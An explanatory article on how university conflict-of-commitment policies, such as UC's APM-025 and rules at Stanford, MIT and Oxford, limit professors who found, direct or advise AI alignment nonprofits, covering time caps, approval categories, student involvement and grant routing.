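# Professors who lead or advise AI alignment nonprofits, and university rules on conflict of commitment

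## What a dual position is and what conflict of commitment means

Some university professors also found, direct or advise alignment nonprofits, whose main work is research or advocacy aimed at making AI systems safe and faithful to human intent. Anyone who holds a university post and a role at an outside organisation at the same time has a dual position. Universities commonly permit dual positions, but they limit the hours, require permission for some roles and ask for regular disclosure. These rules are based on the idea of conflict of commitment, which means outside activity that interferes with a professor's duties to the university, whether or not money is involved.

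The practical question is whether a full-time professor can also run a research organisation. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists Steinhardt as both an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is a full professor at the Université de Montréal and also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit founded in 2025, according to his website. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, instead left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at the nonprofit Timaeus, as he writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

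### From adviser to chief executive

A dual position can take a few hours a year or amount to a second full-time job. In a lighter role, an unpaid adviser comments on research plans and answers staff questions. ARC Evals' *Yoshua Bengio* lists him as an adviser to that group, which tests AI models and is now known as METR. A paid consultant may do much the same work for a fee. The University of California's policy on conflict of commitment for general-campus faculty, APM-025, treats professional advice that furthers an outside body's interests as consulting, "whether compensated or uncompensated", as UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* puts it.

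A board member carries more responsibility, since the board oversees the organisation and usually appoints its chief executive, but it may meet only a few times a year. A part-time researcher works regular hours for the nonprofit, often on problems close to those of the professor's university group. An executive manages staff, money and deadlines, including during term. The largest commitment is that of a full-time executive on unpaid leave, who keeps the university post but draws no salary from it and has reduced duties or none there.

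University administrators rank these roles in a slightly different order. In UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)*, the roles most likely to create a conflict include outside employment, research for an outside organisation, founding a company and any executive or managerial position. Consulting and board membership carry less risk, and reviewing manuscripts or speaking at academic conferences carries hardly any. A part-time researcher's role therefore concerns the university more than a board member's, even though the board member has more authority in the nonprofit. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* places a role in the highest-risk group if the professor does for a third party the kind of work that qualified them for the university post, or if the role demands a significant professional commitment.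 Part-time alignment research by an alignment professor meets the first condition even when the hours are short.

Titles don't reliably show what someone does. *Faculty Employment Outside of the University* (Euben, 2004), a survey by the counsel to the American Association of University Professors, describes a dispute at Columbia University over a professor who was chair and chief executive of a private company. Columbia argued in 2003 that the chief executive's post created an appearance of competing demands on her time, and that the job was full-time and so broke the university's limit of one day a week on outside work. She answered that she was only a consultant to the company, and that nobody had defined the "day" or the "week". The court had not ruled when Euben wrote.

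It can be just as hard to tell from outside what role a professor holds at an alignment nonprofit. LawZero's website biography of Jacob Steinhardt covers his work at Transluce and Berkeley but does not list a LawZero title. In one version of its 2023 launch announcement, Timaeus named Murfet as research director while he was still at Melbourne; in another, it credited him only with establishing the research agenda. Readers could take him for either an executive with a dual position or an outside collaborator, depending on which version they read.

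### Joint appointments and departures

A joint appointment is narrower than a dual position. The two institutions sign a formal agreement that divides the professor's time, pay and duties between them. Each pays for a known share of the working week, and the hours at the second institution are part of the job rather than an addition to it.

Much of what people in alignment research call a "joint appointment" is a professorship plus an outside role, for which the professor must get any necessary approval separately. Without an agreement to split the post, the university still expects the professor to work for it full-time and counts the nonprofit work as outside activity, and the nonprofit has no say in how much the professor teaches.

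Some universities almost never let their professors hold a second faculty position at another university. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Managing Faculty Appointments and Conflicts* bars a professor with a tenured or tenure-track position from holding another one elsewhere. Exceptions are "extremely rare" and need the consent of the head of the unit, the dean and the provost, who is the university's chief academic officer. The ban covers institutions of higher education, so it does not by itself stop a professor from working for an alignment nonprofit.

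Someone who has resigned no longer has a dual position. They owe their former employer no working time, and its limits on outside work no longer apply, except those attached to any honorary or part-time title they keep. Murfet is now on the founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under its original name, Sequent, as a merger of effort between Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

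### Conflicts of time and conflicts of money

Under the University of California's definition, a conflict of commitment occurs when a professor's outside activities interfere with their professional obligations to the university. Long hours of outside work are therefore a conflict only if the university work suffers. Columbia University's *Conflict of Commitment* emphasizes competing demands on "time and energy" that would interfere with the person's responsibilities. Duke University's *Individual Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment in Research* sets a lower threshold, since a conflict may arise from commitments that "might appear to compromise" a professor's ability to do the job. A professor who is a nonprofit's chief executive but never misses a class or a committee meeting could have no conflict under California's definition and still have one under Duke's.

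Court decisions give some idea of what counts as interference. Euben describes a medical professor at West Virginia University who practised emergency medicine in his off-duty hours until his dean told him to stop. The state's supreme court upheld his right to the outside work under the faculty manual. It found no effect on his ability to teach, and thought his students had gained from what he learned in the emergency room. A tenured professor at the University of Minnesota was dismissed after he tried to hold a second full-time post at a university in North Carolina without disclosing it, and was away for three working days each week. The appeals court accepted that his teaching and scholarship might not have suffered, but it upheld the dismissal, partly because the absences kept him from working full-time at Minnesota. Neither case involved a nonprofit, but together they suggest that good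 teaching is a stronger defence when professors do outside work in their own time than when they take days from the university.

A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a financial or personal interest that could bias a professor's judgement in university work. A professor who owns shares in an AI company and tests its model for safety in her university laboratory has a conflict of interest, because she stands to gain if the model passes. She has no conflict of commitment, because the shares take up none of her time. A professor who directs an alignment nonprofit without pay and cancels a month of seminars to finish its grant applications has only a conflict of commitment, as long as his university research does not affect the nonprofit. A professor has both if she holds equity in a start-up, spends three days of every teaching week there, and compares its product with its rivals' in her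 university research.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its founder cannot own stock in it or profit from its sale. That removes one common source of bias, but it doesn't reduce the hours the founder spends on the nonprofit. The founder can also still have a conflict of interest, because they may draw a salary from the nonprofit or simply want it to succeed. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's definition of a conflict of interest also covers a professor who could use the university post to benefit "a third party" at the university's expense, and a nonprofit can be that third party. For example, a founder could use a university study to promote the nonprofit's software over a better alternative.

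Samsa (2020), in *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, quotes a description from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, that covers both conflict of interest and conflict of commitment: the risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence how a professional acts on a primary one. The Institute nonetheless recommended considering the two separately. This is useful in practice because disclosure partly remedies a biased judgement, since readers can discount the result or a colleague without a stake can repeat the work, but it does not replace the time a doctoral student loses when a supervisor works elsewhere. APM-025 accordingly deals only with conflict of commitment and leaves conflict of interest to other policies.

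### Why universities have these rules

The simplest reason is that the university pays a full-time salary. Under the purpose clause of APM-025, professors owe the University of California "their primary professional allegiance", and their teaching, research and scholarly development should receive "the largest commitment of time and energy". Professors can have other commitments under this clause, as long as the university comes first. The same wording on allegiance appears in the University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020). The university later revised other parts of the policy, and its *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023) set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for implementing the changes.

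Students and colleagues need access to the professor as well. APM-025 therefore requires a "significant presence on campus" during every term of active service, which includes meeting classes, keeping office hours, being accessible to students and staff, and sharing the department's service work. A professor who does excellent research from a nonprofit's office across town may still not meet this requirement. Euben reports a similar case at the University of Nebraska, where a chemist did research in a home laboratory that he also used for his private company. The university gave him no credit for that research when it set salary increases, and a federal court accepted that it had a legitimate interest in having him work on campus.

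Universities also have an interest in the research itself. In 1990 guidelines that Euben quotes, the Association of Academic Health Centers called it inappropriate for professors to divert research opportunities or financial support to other institutions without prior approval. This concern applies to alignment nonprofits because a professor with two affiliations can often choose which of them applies for a grant. Illinois also warns that if its professors hold even an unpaid honorary title elsewhere, the other institution may get the credit for their publications.

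Universities still want their professors to do useful work outside the university. APM-025 describes public service as an obligation of faculty, "within limits", partly because it provides practical experience of value to teaching and research. Euben adds that outside work helps universities recruit and keep good people, and can lead to internships and jobs for students. Universities therefore usually manage outside work rather than forbid it. The University of Iowa's *The Principle of Conflict of Commitment* notes that the university's policy prohibits very few professional activities. When a professor discloses one that may cause a conflict, the head of department draws up a plan to protect the professor's university work. The plan can include cutting back the outside activity.

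### The working year and tenure

The type of appointment determines how much of a professor's year the university pays for. An academic-year appointment covers the teaching terms, typically about nine months, even if the university spreads the salary over twelve. A fiscal-year appointment covers all twelve months, less vacation. Professors on academic-year appointments therefore have the summer largely free to run a nonprofit, unless they take extra university pay for those months. Rules on outside work also differ by appointment. According to its *Annual Report on Compensated Outside Professional Activities*, the University of California allows academic-year faculty 39 days of outside activities and fiscal-year faculty 48. Iowa has separate disclosure thresholds for the two groups.

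Tenure is an appointment without an end date, which the university can terminate only for serious cause or in exceptional circumstances such as a financial emergency. In North America, assistant professors usually work towards it for several years and often receive it when they are promoted to associate professor. Tenure protects professors who take up unpopular subjects or publish unwelcome results, but it doesn't exempt them from the duties of the post, as the Minnesota professor found. It also gives them more to lose by leaving, since resigning to join a nonprofit means exchanging a permanent job for one that depends on the next grant. Unpaid leave lets a professor try the outside role first without giving up the post.

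## How much time a professor may spend on outside work

A time cap limits how much outside work a professor may do in a given period, and one day a week is common. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* lets full-time professors spend an average of one working day a week on outside professional activities during the academic year, provided their university duties don't suffer. The University of California converts the same idea into a fixed number of days, which readers can use to work out how much of the work of running a nonprofit a full-time professor there could do.

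### The cap at the University of California

The University of California's policy APM-025 allows academic-year professors 39 days of outside work, or about one day for each week of their nine months of service. Fiscal-year professors are allowed 48 days, or one day a week for all but about four weeks of the year. The university's 2023 letter on the latest revision of the policy lists no change to these limits.

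The cap applies to all of a professor's outside roles together. APM-025 sorts activities into three categories by risk. Category I activities need prior approval and Category II activities need only a yearly report, but days spent on either count toward the same 39- or 48-day cap. Under the 39-day cap, a professor who spends 25 days a year as a nonprofit's research director has 14 left for consulting, expert testimony and other work in these two categories. Category III covers ordinary scholarly work, which does not count toward the cap.

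Unpaid work also counts towards the cap, but the rules on unpaid board service are less clear. UCLA's *Appendix 19*, a set of questions and answers for faculty, excludes unpaid service on a nonprofit's board from Category II, while UCLA's 2025-26 memo lists board service without that exception. A UCLA professor on the board of an alignment nonprofit would be wise to ask before leaving those days out of the count.

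Unused days expire at the end of the year, so a professor who uses only 10 this year still has 39 next year. The University of California expects professors to spread their days evenly across the periods they work for it, but the firm limit is the yearly total. At five days a week, 39 days last less than eight weeks and 48 last less than ten. A professor who started full-time work at a nonprofit on the first day of the autumn term would run out of days before the term ended, after missing about eight weeks of classes and office hours.

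A professor who wants more days needs written approval from the chancellor, who heads the campus, before doing the extra work. Campuses have handled such requests differently. According to UC Davis' *Outside Activity Tracking in OATS*, a professor who expects to exceed the limit should consult the department chair and file a "Request to Exceed Time Threshold". UC Davis' *UC OATS APM 025/671 Outside Professional Activities Guidance*, revised in July 2026, adds that the professor may have to take leave without pay, during which the limit does not apply. UC Santa Barbara (2021) told its professors that exceptions "are not permitted".

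### Summers

Academic-year professors face no limit on outside days in the summer unless they take summer salary, university pay that typically comes from a research grant or summer-session teaching. While they receive it, they may do outside work one day a week, or eight hours according to UC Santa Cruz's *OATS Summer Salary FAQ*. This allowance is separate from the academic year's 39 days, so a professor who used only 20 of them can't use the other 19 while receiving summer salary.

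Summer salary therefore makes a large difference to how much time a professor can give a nonprofit. Suppose the summer lasts 13 weeks. A professor who takes no summer salary could work at the nonprofit for all 65 weekdays. Adding the 39 days from the academic year makes 104 days, or 40% of a 260-day working year. With nine weeks of summer salary, the total falls to 68 days: 39 in the academic year, nine in the paid weeks and 20 in the other four. With summer salary throughout, the total is 52 days.

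A fiscal-year professor has no free summer and must fit all outside work into 48 days, except work done on approved vacation. A nine-month appointment is therefore much better for someone who wants to lead a nonprofit, although it means giving up summer pay.

### What counts as a day

APM-025 defines a day by "common sense and customary practice" and lets the meaning vary between campuses and disciplines. This leaves room for disputes like the one Euben described at Columbia. However, University of California professors report their outside work in hours, using an online system called UC OATS. UC San Diego counts eight hours in the system as one day. UC Davis uses the same rate, converting 39 days into 312 hours and 48 days into 384.

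Counting outside work in hours rather than customary days can change the total. A professor who works for 12 hours at a nonprofit on a Saturday has used one day by custom, but a day and a half in UC OATS. Short tasks can create a larger difference. Two half-hour calls every weekday add up to five hours a week, or 195 hours over a 39-week academic year. In UC OATS that is more than 24 of the 39 days allowed, but a professor who thinks in whole days might not count any of it.

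Some kinds of work have their own rule for converting hours into days. At UC Santa Cruz, six "podium" hours of additional teaching count as a day, presumably because lectures also take time to prepare. Practice has varied at other universities too. Harvard had a 20% policy from 1948, which an administrator quoted in The Harvard Crimson (1999) interpreted as "a rigid one eight-hour day a week".

Professors mostly track their own hours of outside work. UCLA makes them responsible for doing so, and department chairs review their yearly reports. A chair can ask about a report of 300 hours but has no timesheet to compare it with.

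### Part-time appointments

The University of California reduces the cap on outside work time for part-time professors in proportion to their appointments. This lower cap applies only to their normal university working hours, and they may do additional outside work in the time the university does not pay for.

An academic year of 39 weeks has 195 weekdays, and a full-time professor may spend 39 of them on outside work. A professor on a 50% appointment may spend up to 19.5 days of university time on outside work, and also has the 97.5 weekdays that the appointment doesn't cover. The total is 117 days, or three days a week, which is enough for a half-time job at a nonprofit plus half a day of outside work each week in university time.

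The University of California's July 2024 text of APM-025 exempts faculty with appointments below 50% from the time limits on outside work, as long as that work does not interfere with their duties. Dropping from a 50% to a 49% appointment frees only about two more weekdays over the academic year, but it also removes the numerical limit on outside work during university hours. APM-025's requirements for prior approval and yearly reports also stop applying below 50%.

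Stanford uses a formula for part-time professors. Under Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities*, the number of consulting days allowed in a 13-week quarter is

13F + (1 − F) × 6 × 13,

where F is the fraction of full-time duty. The first term is the usual one day a week, reduced in proportion. The second covers the time that the professor does not owe to Stanford, and assumes that people may work six days a week in it. For a 75% appointment the formula gives 9.75 + 19.5 = 29.25 days a quarter. For a 50% appointment it gives 45.5, or three and a half days a week, which is half a day more than at the University of California because of the six-day week.

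The calculator in the University of Oregon's *Conflicts of Commitment* computes the number of days allowed per term as 78 − 65F. This is algebraically equivalent to Stanford's formula, so the two universities allow the same number of days.

### Leading a nonprofit one day a week

Eight hours a week is enough for some senior roles. A research director could hold a two-hour research meeting, meet with four project leaders for an hour each, and spend the remaining two hours reading drafts. Someone else would have to supervise the daily work, but the director could still choose the problems and judge the results.

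A professor serving as chief executive would find it much harder to stay within a cap of one day a week. Hiring, fundraising, budgets and staff disputes all have to fit into the same eight hours, and many of these tasks come at times the professor doesn't choose. A week spent on a grant application uses five weeks' allowance. To stay within the cap during term, the professor would probably need a deputy with real authority on the other four days, and would have to leave long trips and planning for the summer. This arrangement might work for a nonprofit with three employees, but it is unlikely to work for one with thirty unless the deputy is in effect its chief executive.

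Company directors have legal duties that continue even after they have used up the days their university allows for outside work. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 5 of 2004* (2004), an academic who holds an outside directorship must consult the heads of department and division if 30 days a year may not be enough to carry out those duties. Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) don't let a professor in normal full-time service be chief executive of an outside organization, however few hours the job takes.

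### Limits at other universities

The "day a week" allows different amounts of outside work at different universities, partly because they measure it differently. Columbia University's *Outside Interests and Employment* limits outside work to an average of 20% of a professor's time during the period in which the professor owes service to the university. MIT also uses 20%, but of "institutional time", the time someone generally needs to fulfil their responsibilities there. That allows eight hours of outside work a week if institutional time is 40 hours, and 12 if it is 60. MIT doesn't ask anyone to report hours or days.

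The University of Oxford's *Holding outside appointments* (2024) uses a notional day of 7.5 hours and limits a day of continuous work to 12 hours. Stanford allows 10 hours for each day of consulting, so 39 days come to 390 hours there, compared with 312 in the University of California's reporting system, which counts 8 hours per day.

| University | Limit for a full-time professor | Hours in a day | Total hours |
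|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, academic-year | 39 days a year, with summers free unless the university pays for them | 8 | 312 |
| University of California, fiscal-year | 48 days a year | 8 | 384 |
| Stanford University | 13 days a quarter, or 39 over three quarters | 10 | 390 |
| Columbia University | average of 20% of time | no figure | no figure |
| MIT | 20% of institutional time | no figure | no figure |
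| University of Oxford | 30 days a year without loss of salary | 7.5 | 225 |

Oxford's limit of 30 days looks the strictest, and it covers the full year from October to September, including the summer. Academics can exceed it if their divisional board approves, but Oxford recommends deducting 1/260 of a full-time salary for each extra day, even when the outside work is unpaid. An academic who spent 60 days a year on a nonprofit would exceed the limit by 30 days and lose about 11.5% of salary. Associate professors whose main employer is an Oxford college face no limit from the university, though their college may have one.

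At Stanford, a professor who expects to consult for 20 days in the autumn can make up for it by consulting less in later quarters, if they tell the department chair or dean in advance. If a professor takes too many days without approval, Stanford may seek repayment of the salary and benefits for the extra days. MIT asks a professor who expects to exceed the limit to inform a supervisor and update their disclosure of the activity.

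Universities also differ in which work they count, and for alignment nonprofits this may matter more than the number of days. Stanford does not count service to US charities if the professor receives no more than a modest honorarium, so an unpaid adviser to an American alignment nonprofit would probably use none of the 13 days. The University of California treats the same advice as consulting and counts it toward the cap. Columbia also applies its limit to both paid and unpaid work.

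None of these numbers is based on a measurement of how much outside work harms teaching or research. Stanford acknowledges in its policy that its limit of 130 hours a quarter comes from "subjective judgments" about how long professors and businesses work. Staying under the limit is therefore weak evidence that a professor's outside work isn't harming their teaching or research.

### What a cap does not measure

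Evening and weekend work is hard to classify, because professors have few fixed hours and many do university work at those times. APM-025 has no separate rule for evenings and weekends, so a full-time professor who runs a nonprofit only in the evenings can still reach the cap. Oxford, by contrast, requires no approval for unpaid work that takes no time the university could reasonably expect to have, and its guidance accepts that many outside interests occupy only a person's own time. But it is hard to say whether an evening is an academic's own time if they would otherwise have spent it on a student's thesis.

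MIT's rules on outside work are also hard to reconcile. MIT lets professors spend a fifth of their institutional time on outside work, but in its guidance on conflict of commitment, it also expects them to do this work "outside your MIT Institutional Time" (MIT, 2025). A professor could follow both rules only by not counting the permitted fifth as MIT time.

Attention is even harder to measure. A professor whose nonprofit may run out of money in March can think about payroll during a doctoral student's presentation and record no outside hours for it. Under Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*, a conflict of commitment usually involves an allocation of time that creates "a risk of divided loyalty". A university can easily limit the time but not the divided loyalty. Columbia warns that a conflict may exist even when a professor observes the 20% limit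 or does the outside work in the summer.

For alignment professors, the hardest work to classify is research that serves both employers. If a professor spends an afternoon on a method for detecting deception in language models that both her university group and her nonprofit plan to use, the afternoon could count as university research, outside work or some of each. At UCLA, research counts as an outside activity if the professor seeks to run the grant through another institution, or if that institution pays her or gives her more than a brief or honorary appointment. It can also count if she otherwise works under the other institution's auspices. Evidence of that includes her being in residence there, or the institution having a claim to the credit or the intellectual property. Identical work could therefore count against one professor's 39 days but not another's.

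MIT tries to prevent the overlap by requiring outside work to be "separate and distinct" from a professor's university research, with different goals and results. For instance, a professor who studies one drug-delivery pathway at MIT should work on entirely different pathways or subjects outside. This makes it easier to tell which hours count as outside work. But a professor who studies deception in language models at MIT would have to work on something else at an alignment nonprofit, even if the nonprofit wanted her for that expertise.

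## Which outside roles and shared resources need permission

A professor who gives a nonprofit two hours a week is well under the time cap but may still need permission for the role. At the University of California, this depends mainly on which of APM-025's three categories the role falls into. Other rules apply if the professor wants to involve students or use university equipment or grant money in the work.

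### The three categories

Category I covers executive posts, outside employment, outside research and administering a grant for another organisation, all of which need prior written approval. Category II activities need only a yearly report and tend to be shorter. UCLA includes consulting, board membership and workshops for industry in this category. Category III covers ordinary scholarly work, which needs neither approval nor a report.

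Category I's test of doing expert work for a third party would, read literally, cover every consultant, but APM-025 lists consulting under Category II. An activity's category therefore depends more on the policy's examples than on its tests. The table applies those examples to the usual roles at an alignment nonprofit.

| Role at the nonprofit | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or research director | I | executive or managerial post |
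| Part-time researcher, paid or unpaid | I | research for an outside organisation |
| Visiting or honorary fellow | I | outside appointment |
| Lead researcher on the nonprofit's own grant | I | outside research; the proposal needs a separate exception |
| Board member | II | listed example |
| Adviser or consultant | II | listed example |
| Manuscript reviewer or conference speaker | III | ordinary scholarly work |

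The University of California exempts work for professional societies from its Category I rules on management and grants. A statistician can serve as an officer of a scholarly society without permission, even though the post is managerial, and grant applications made on the society's behalf are also exempt. APM-025 doesn't define a professional society, but the term usually means a membership organization for people in one discipline. A nonprofit laboratory with its own research staff would not normally qualify.

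The current version of APM-025 is narrower than the University of California first proposed. A draft from September 2022 would have required approval for some outside activities whether or not they drew on a professor's academic expertise. Reviewers across the campuses objected, and the university kept the older definition, which covers only activities that draw on that expertise. A computer scientist who directs an alignment nonprofit's research therefore needs approval. A historian who keeps the nonprofit's accounts at weekends probably falls outside the policy, although she must still do her university job properly.

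The final revisions spell out that honorary, visiting and adjunct appointments at outside research institutes belong in Category I, even if unpaid. The University of California's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions* limits this to cases where the campus has no agreement with the outside institution covering the activity. So a professor who comments on a nonprofit's research plans as an adviser needs no permission, but she probably does if the nonprofit makes her a "visiting fellow" for the same work.

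### Founders, advisers and mixed roles

APM-025 mentions founding "a company", which leaves some doubt about whether founding a nonprofit is covered. The word may be deliberately narrow, since other entries in the same list cover trusts, foundations and organisations. But the list only gives examples, and starting a nonprofit can take as much time as starting a business.

Whether "company" includes nonprofits seldom matters in practice, because most founders go on to run the organisation or do research there, and both are Category I whatever its legal form. Older guidance from UC San Diego's engineering school, *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members (APM 025)*, explicitly covers executive posts in a "for-profit or not-for-profit business". The word "company" would matter only for a professor who helps set up a nonprofit and then only sits on its board. Professors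 who are unsure whether an activity creates a conflict are supposed to disclose it to the department chair.

An unpaid adviser can move into Category I without a change of title or pay. Suppose a professor begins by commenting on a nonprofit's research plans once a month, which is consulting. If a year later she is choosing its projects, assigning staff and deciding when results are ready to publish, she is managing research. Lee (2024), the vice provost at UC Santa Cruz, reminded professors in *Policy Reminders for Outside Professional Activities* that the nature of the activity or relationship determines the category, regardless of pay.

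No rule defines exactly when advice becomes direction. Two practical signs are whether the staff could ignore what a professor says and whether her name is on the nonprofit's grant proposals. UC San Diego's *Exceptions to Conduct Research Outside the University FAQs* treats anyone included on a proposal as conducting research, unless the proposal mentions them only to describe their role in the organisation and they do no work on the project. An adviser could easily miss the change, because a Category II activity has no approval to renew and the question might not come up until she fills in her yearly report.

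If an activity fits two categories, the stricter one applies. A board member is normally in Category II, but one who steps in as acting chief executive when the director quits moves into Category I and needs approval first. The nonprofit may need someone within days, but campuses want several weeks' notice.

### How approval works

Under APM-025, the chancellor decides whether to approve Category I activities and can delegate that decision. A vice chancellor decides at UCLA, the provost at UC Davis, and the vice provost for academic affairs at UC Santa Cruz. At UC Santa Cruz, the request goes from the professor to the department chair, then to the dean, and then to the vice provost. The deadline in the campus manual is 45 days before the activity starts. Lee's memo gave a minimum of four weeks, or eight to twelve if the professor also wants leave.

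UC Davis recommends allowing eight weeks for review, which became more detailed for new requests in July 2026. Professors must now complete a form on whether the role is paid, involves management, and overlaps with their university-administered research. They must also explain how the activity "enhances the mission of the University". If the role is a formal appointment, they attach the contract or letter, which can be a draft.

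The engineering school's guidance, which includes a form dated 2014, gives more detail on how an administrator might weigh a request. Possible criteria include the organisation's size, the benefit to society, how far the professor could separate the two jobs, and whether anyone else could make the same contribution. An alignment nonprofit could make a good case on social benefit, but it might find it harder to show that the jobs are separate if the professor's university group works on the same problems.

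Administrators can also attach conditions to their approval. The San Diego guidance suggests monitoring by a faculty panel, regular reports to the chair and dean, and naming the outside affiliation on all the professor's publications. Approval could end if the organisation grew beyond a set size. Approval could also last only until the organisation finds another executive, or depend on the professor taking leave or a smaller appointment.

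Approval usually lasts one fiscal year, though APM-025 allows up to five years and UC Davis up to three. A founder who expects to lead a nonprofit for a decade would have to renew approval several times, and the university can reconsider each time. Davis also calls for a new review when, for example, unpaid work becomes paid, the professor's role changes, or students become involved for the first time.

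UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies* lists possible breaches: starting a Category I activity or involving a student without approval, exceeding the time limits, and describing outside work inaccurately. A UC Davis professor who applies for approval after the start date must state in the system that the work began without permission.

Under the 2022 draft of the current policy, a breach can lead to "discipline, corrective action, or administrative remedies". For professors, discipline follows APM-016, the university's policy on faculty discipline, with penalties ranging from written censure to dismissal. Professors can file a grievance with a committee of the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body. A nonprofit's staff page usually doesn't show whether a professor had approval, so a listed executive role is not evidence of a breach.

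### Stricter rules at other universities

California requires permission for management roles rather than banning them. Similarly, Boston University's *Conflict of Commitment Policy* requires professors to get the dean's written approval for any work with managerial or executive responsibilities, however few hours it takes. They also need this approval to join a for-profit company's board, but not a nonprofit's.

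Boston University bans full-time professors outright from holding a tenured or tenure-track position at another educational institution, or any position there that is permanent or takes more than 20% of their time. The ban applies during leave, including unpaid leave. The university makes limited exceptions, such as for service at the National Science Foundation, normally for no more than three years. Like the University of Illinois rule, the ban covers educational institutions, so it would not normally stop a professor from joining an alignment nonprofit.

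Harvard Medical School bars full-time faculty from executive positions in for-profit businesses that do commercial or research work in biomedicine. It defines an executive position as one with responsibility for "a material part of the operation or management of a business". This ban would not prevent a professor from running an alignment nonprofit, but she would have to disclose the job and keep it distinct from her work at Harvard.

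Stanford and MIT have the strictest rules of these universities on leading an outside organization, because they ban outside chief executive posts. Someone who founds a nonprofit while teaching full-time at either one would have to give the chief executive post to someone else or change their own appointment. A founder at a University of California campus could apply to keep both positions, although the time cap might make the chief executive job impractical. The choice of university matters much less for board members and occasional advisers.

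### Involving students

A University of California professor needs written approval before involving a student in outside work if the professor teaches, evaluates or supervises that student, or expects to. This applies to any substantive task, paid or unpaid, even if the professor has no financial interest in it. Under the systemwide policy, APM-025, the department chair decides. At UC Santa Cruz and UC Merced, the decision goes to the dean, who is further from the professor's daily work and perhaps better placed to refuse.

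The rule protects students who may find it hard to refuse an adviser's request. A doctoral student depends on her adviser for recommendations, approval of her thesis, and often funding. If the adviser also runs a nonprofit that needs another programmer, the student may feel that she has to accept an invitation to help.

If the adviser offers her a paid 12-week summer internship at his alignment nonprofit, he needs separate permission to involve her, even if one of the nonprofit's engineers will supervise her day to day. His existing Category I approval covers only his own role there. At UC Davis he would have to give her name, describe the work and its educational benefit, and estimate her hours (480 for 12 full-time weeks). He would also have to disclose any conflict with her university employment or funding and, where appropriate, explain how she will keep making progress on her degree.

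Once the chair approves, the internship must not interfere with her academic obligations or affect his assessment of her other work. He can't mark her down for declining a second summer to finish her thesis, or give her extra credit because the nonprofit liked her code. These duties are difficult to enforce because he judges both the internship and her other work, and may not notice one judgement influencing the other.

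One possible condition in the San Diego guidance is a stronger safeguard. It would bar the professor from being the thesis adviser of a student, or the main supervisor of a postdoctoral researcher, who works or does research at the outside organisation. The student would then have to change advisers or give up the internship. This condition removes the conflict more reliably than a promise to be impartial, but she could lose the adviser who knows her research best.

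He would not need approval to involve the intern if she came from another department and he neither taught her nor expected to, but he would need it if she were about to join his research group in the autumn. If he reduced his appointment below 50%, he would no longer need Category I approval, but the student rule might still apply because UC Santa Cruz's manual lists no exemption from it. Boston University's rule is broader, since professors need the dean's approval for outside work that involves any of the university's students beyond their normal academic pursuits.

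### Using university facilities

The University of California's Standards of Ethical Conduct allow its resources to be used only for activities on its behalf, with limited exceptions. Its Faculty Code of Conduct also prohibits unauthorised use "on a significant scale" for personal, commercial, political or religious purposes. A nonprofit's work doesn't become university work because its aims are charitable, so a professor who trains a model for her nonprofit on the department's computing cluster, or has her university assistant handle its payroll, could break these rules. A few emails from a university account are unlikely to matter. Boston University allows professors "purely incidental" use of its resources but otherwise prohibits using them for outside work, and it counts students and employees as resources.

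Computing time is probably the most valuable facility an alignment researcher could share, and is hard to allocate when one experiment supports both a university paper and a nonprofit's report. The professor needs to settle in advance which organisation the experiment is for, because splitting the bill afterwards does not replace permission.

The nonprofit may be able to pay the university for the work instead. Under *Chapter 1* (2011) of its contracts and grants manual, the University of California charges outside agencies for all direct and indirect expenses of tests or investigations it carries out for them. It accepts only work that extends knowledge or improves teaching, which would exclude routine testing but could include a new study of deceptive behaviour in language models.

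Since the latest revision of APM-025, office space, equipment and staff that an outside body provides to a professor count as compensation for outside work, unless they are gifts with nothing expected in return. A professor who takes no salary from a nonprofit but uses its engineers for her own research may therefore be a compensated participant.

The university's liability and workers' compensation insurance does not cover a professor's activity outside the scope of her university employment. If a former employee sues both the nonprofit and its professor-director, the director would probably have to rely on the nonprofit's insurance or her own.

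### Raising money for a nonprofit

A rule on grant proposals may be the most serious obstacle for a professor who wants to raise research money for a nonprofit. The University of California's *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994) requires anyone who receives any part of their salary through the university, or whose activities use its facilities, to submit their proposals for outside funding through it. The money then goes to the Regents, the university's governing board. Unlike the requirement for Category I approval, this rule has no exemption for professors with appointments below 50%.

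The university's stated reason is that its grant officers need to check matters such as research integrity, intellectual property and conflicts of interest. It also wants to recover overhead, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. As an illustration, assume the university adds 50% to direct research costs for overhead and a nonprofit adds 10%. A grant of $1 million in total would leave about $667,000 for research at the university and $909,000 at the nonprofit. A difference in overhead can give a professor a good reason to prefer the nonprofit and the university a good reason to object.

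Chancellors can grant exceptions in unusual circumstances when doing so is in the university's interest. The professor must keep service to the university clearly distinct from service to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit may not use the university's name. An exception is separate from Category I approval, so a professor with permission to direct a nonprofit's research still needs an exception before joining its grant proposal. UC San Diego does not consider retroactive requests.

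UCLA (2022) also bars proposed outside work that overlaps with the person's research at UCLA, which could be especially difficult for alignment researchers. A professor could not lead the same study in both places, as under MIT's rule on separate outside work. UCLA may also require full-time employees to reduce their university effort while the outside grant lasts. It makes no exceptions for people on H-1B visas, a US work visa for foreign professionals, because their conditions of employment can't change.

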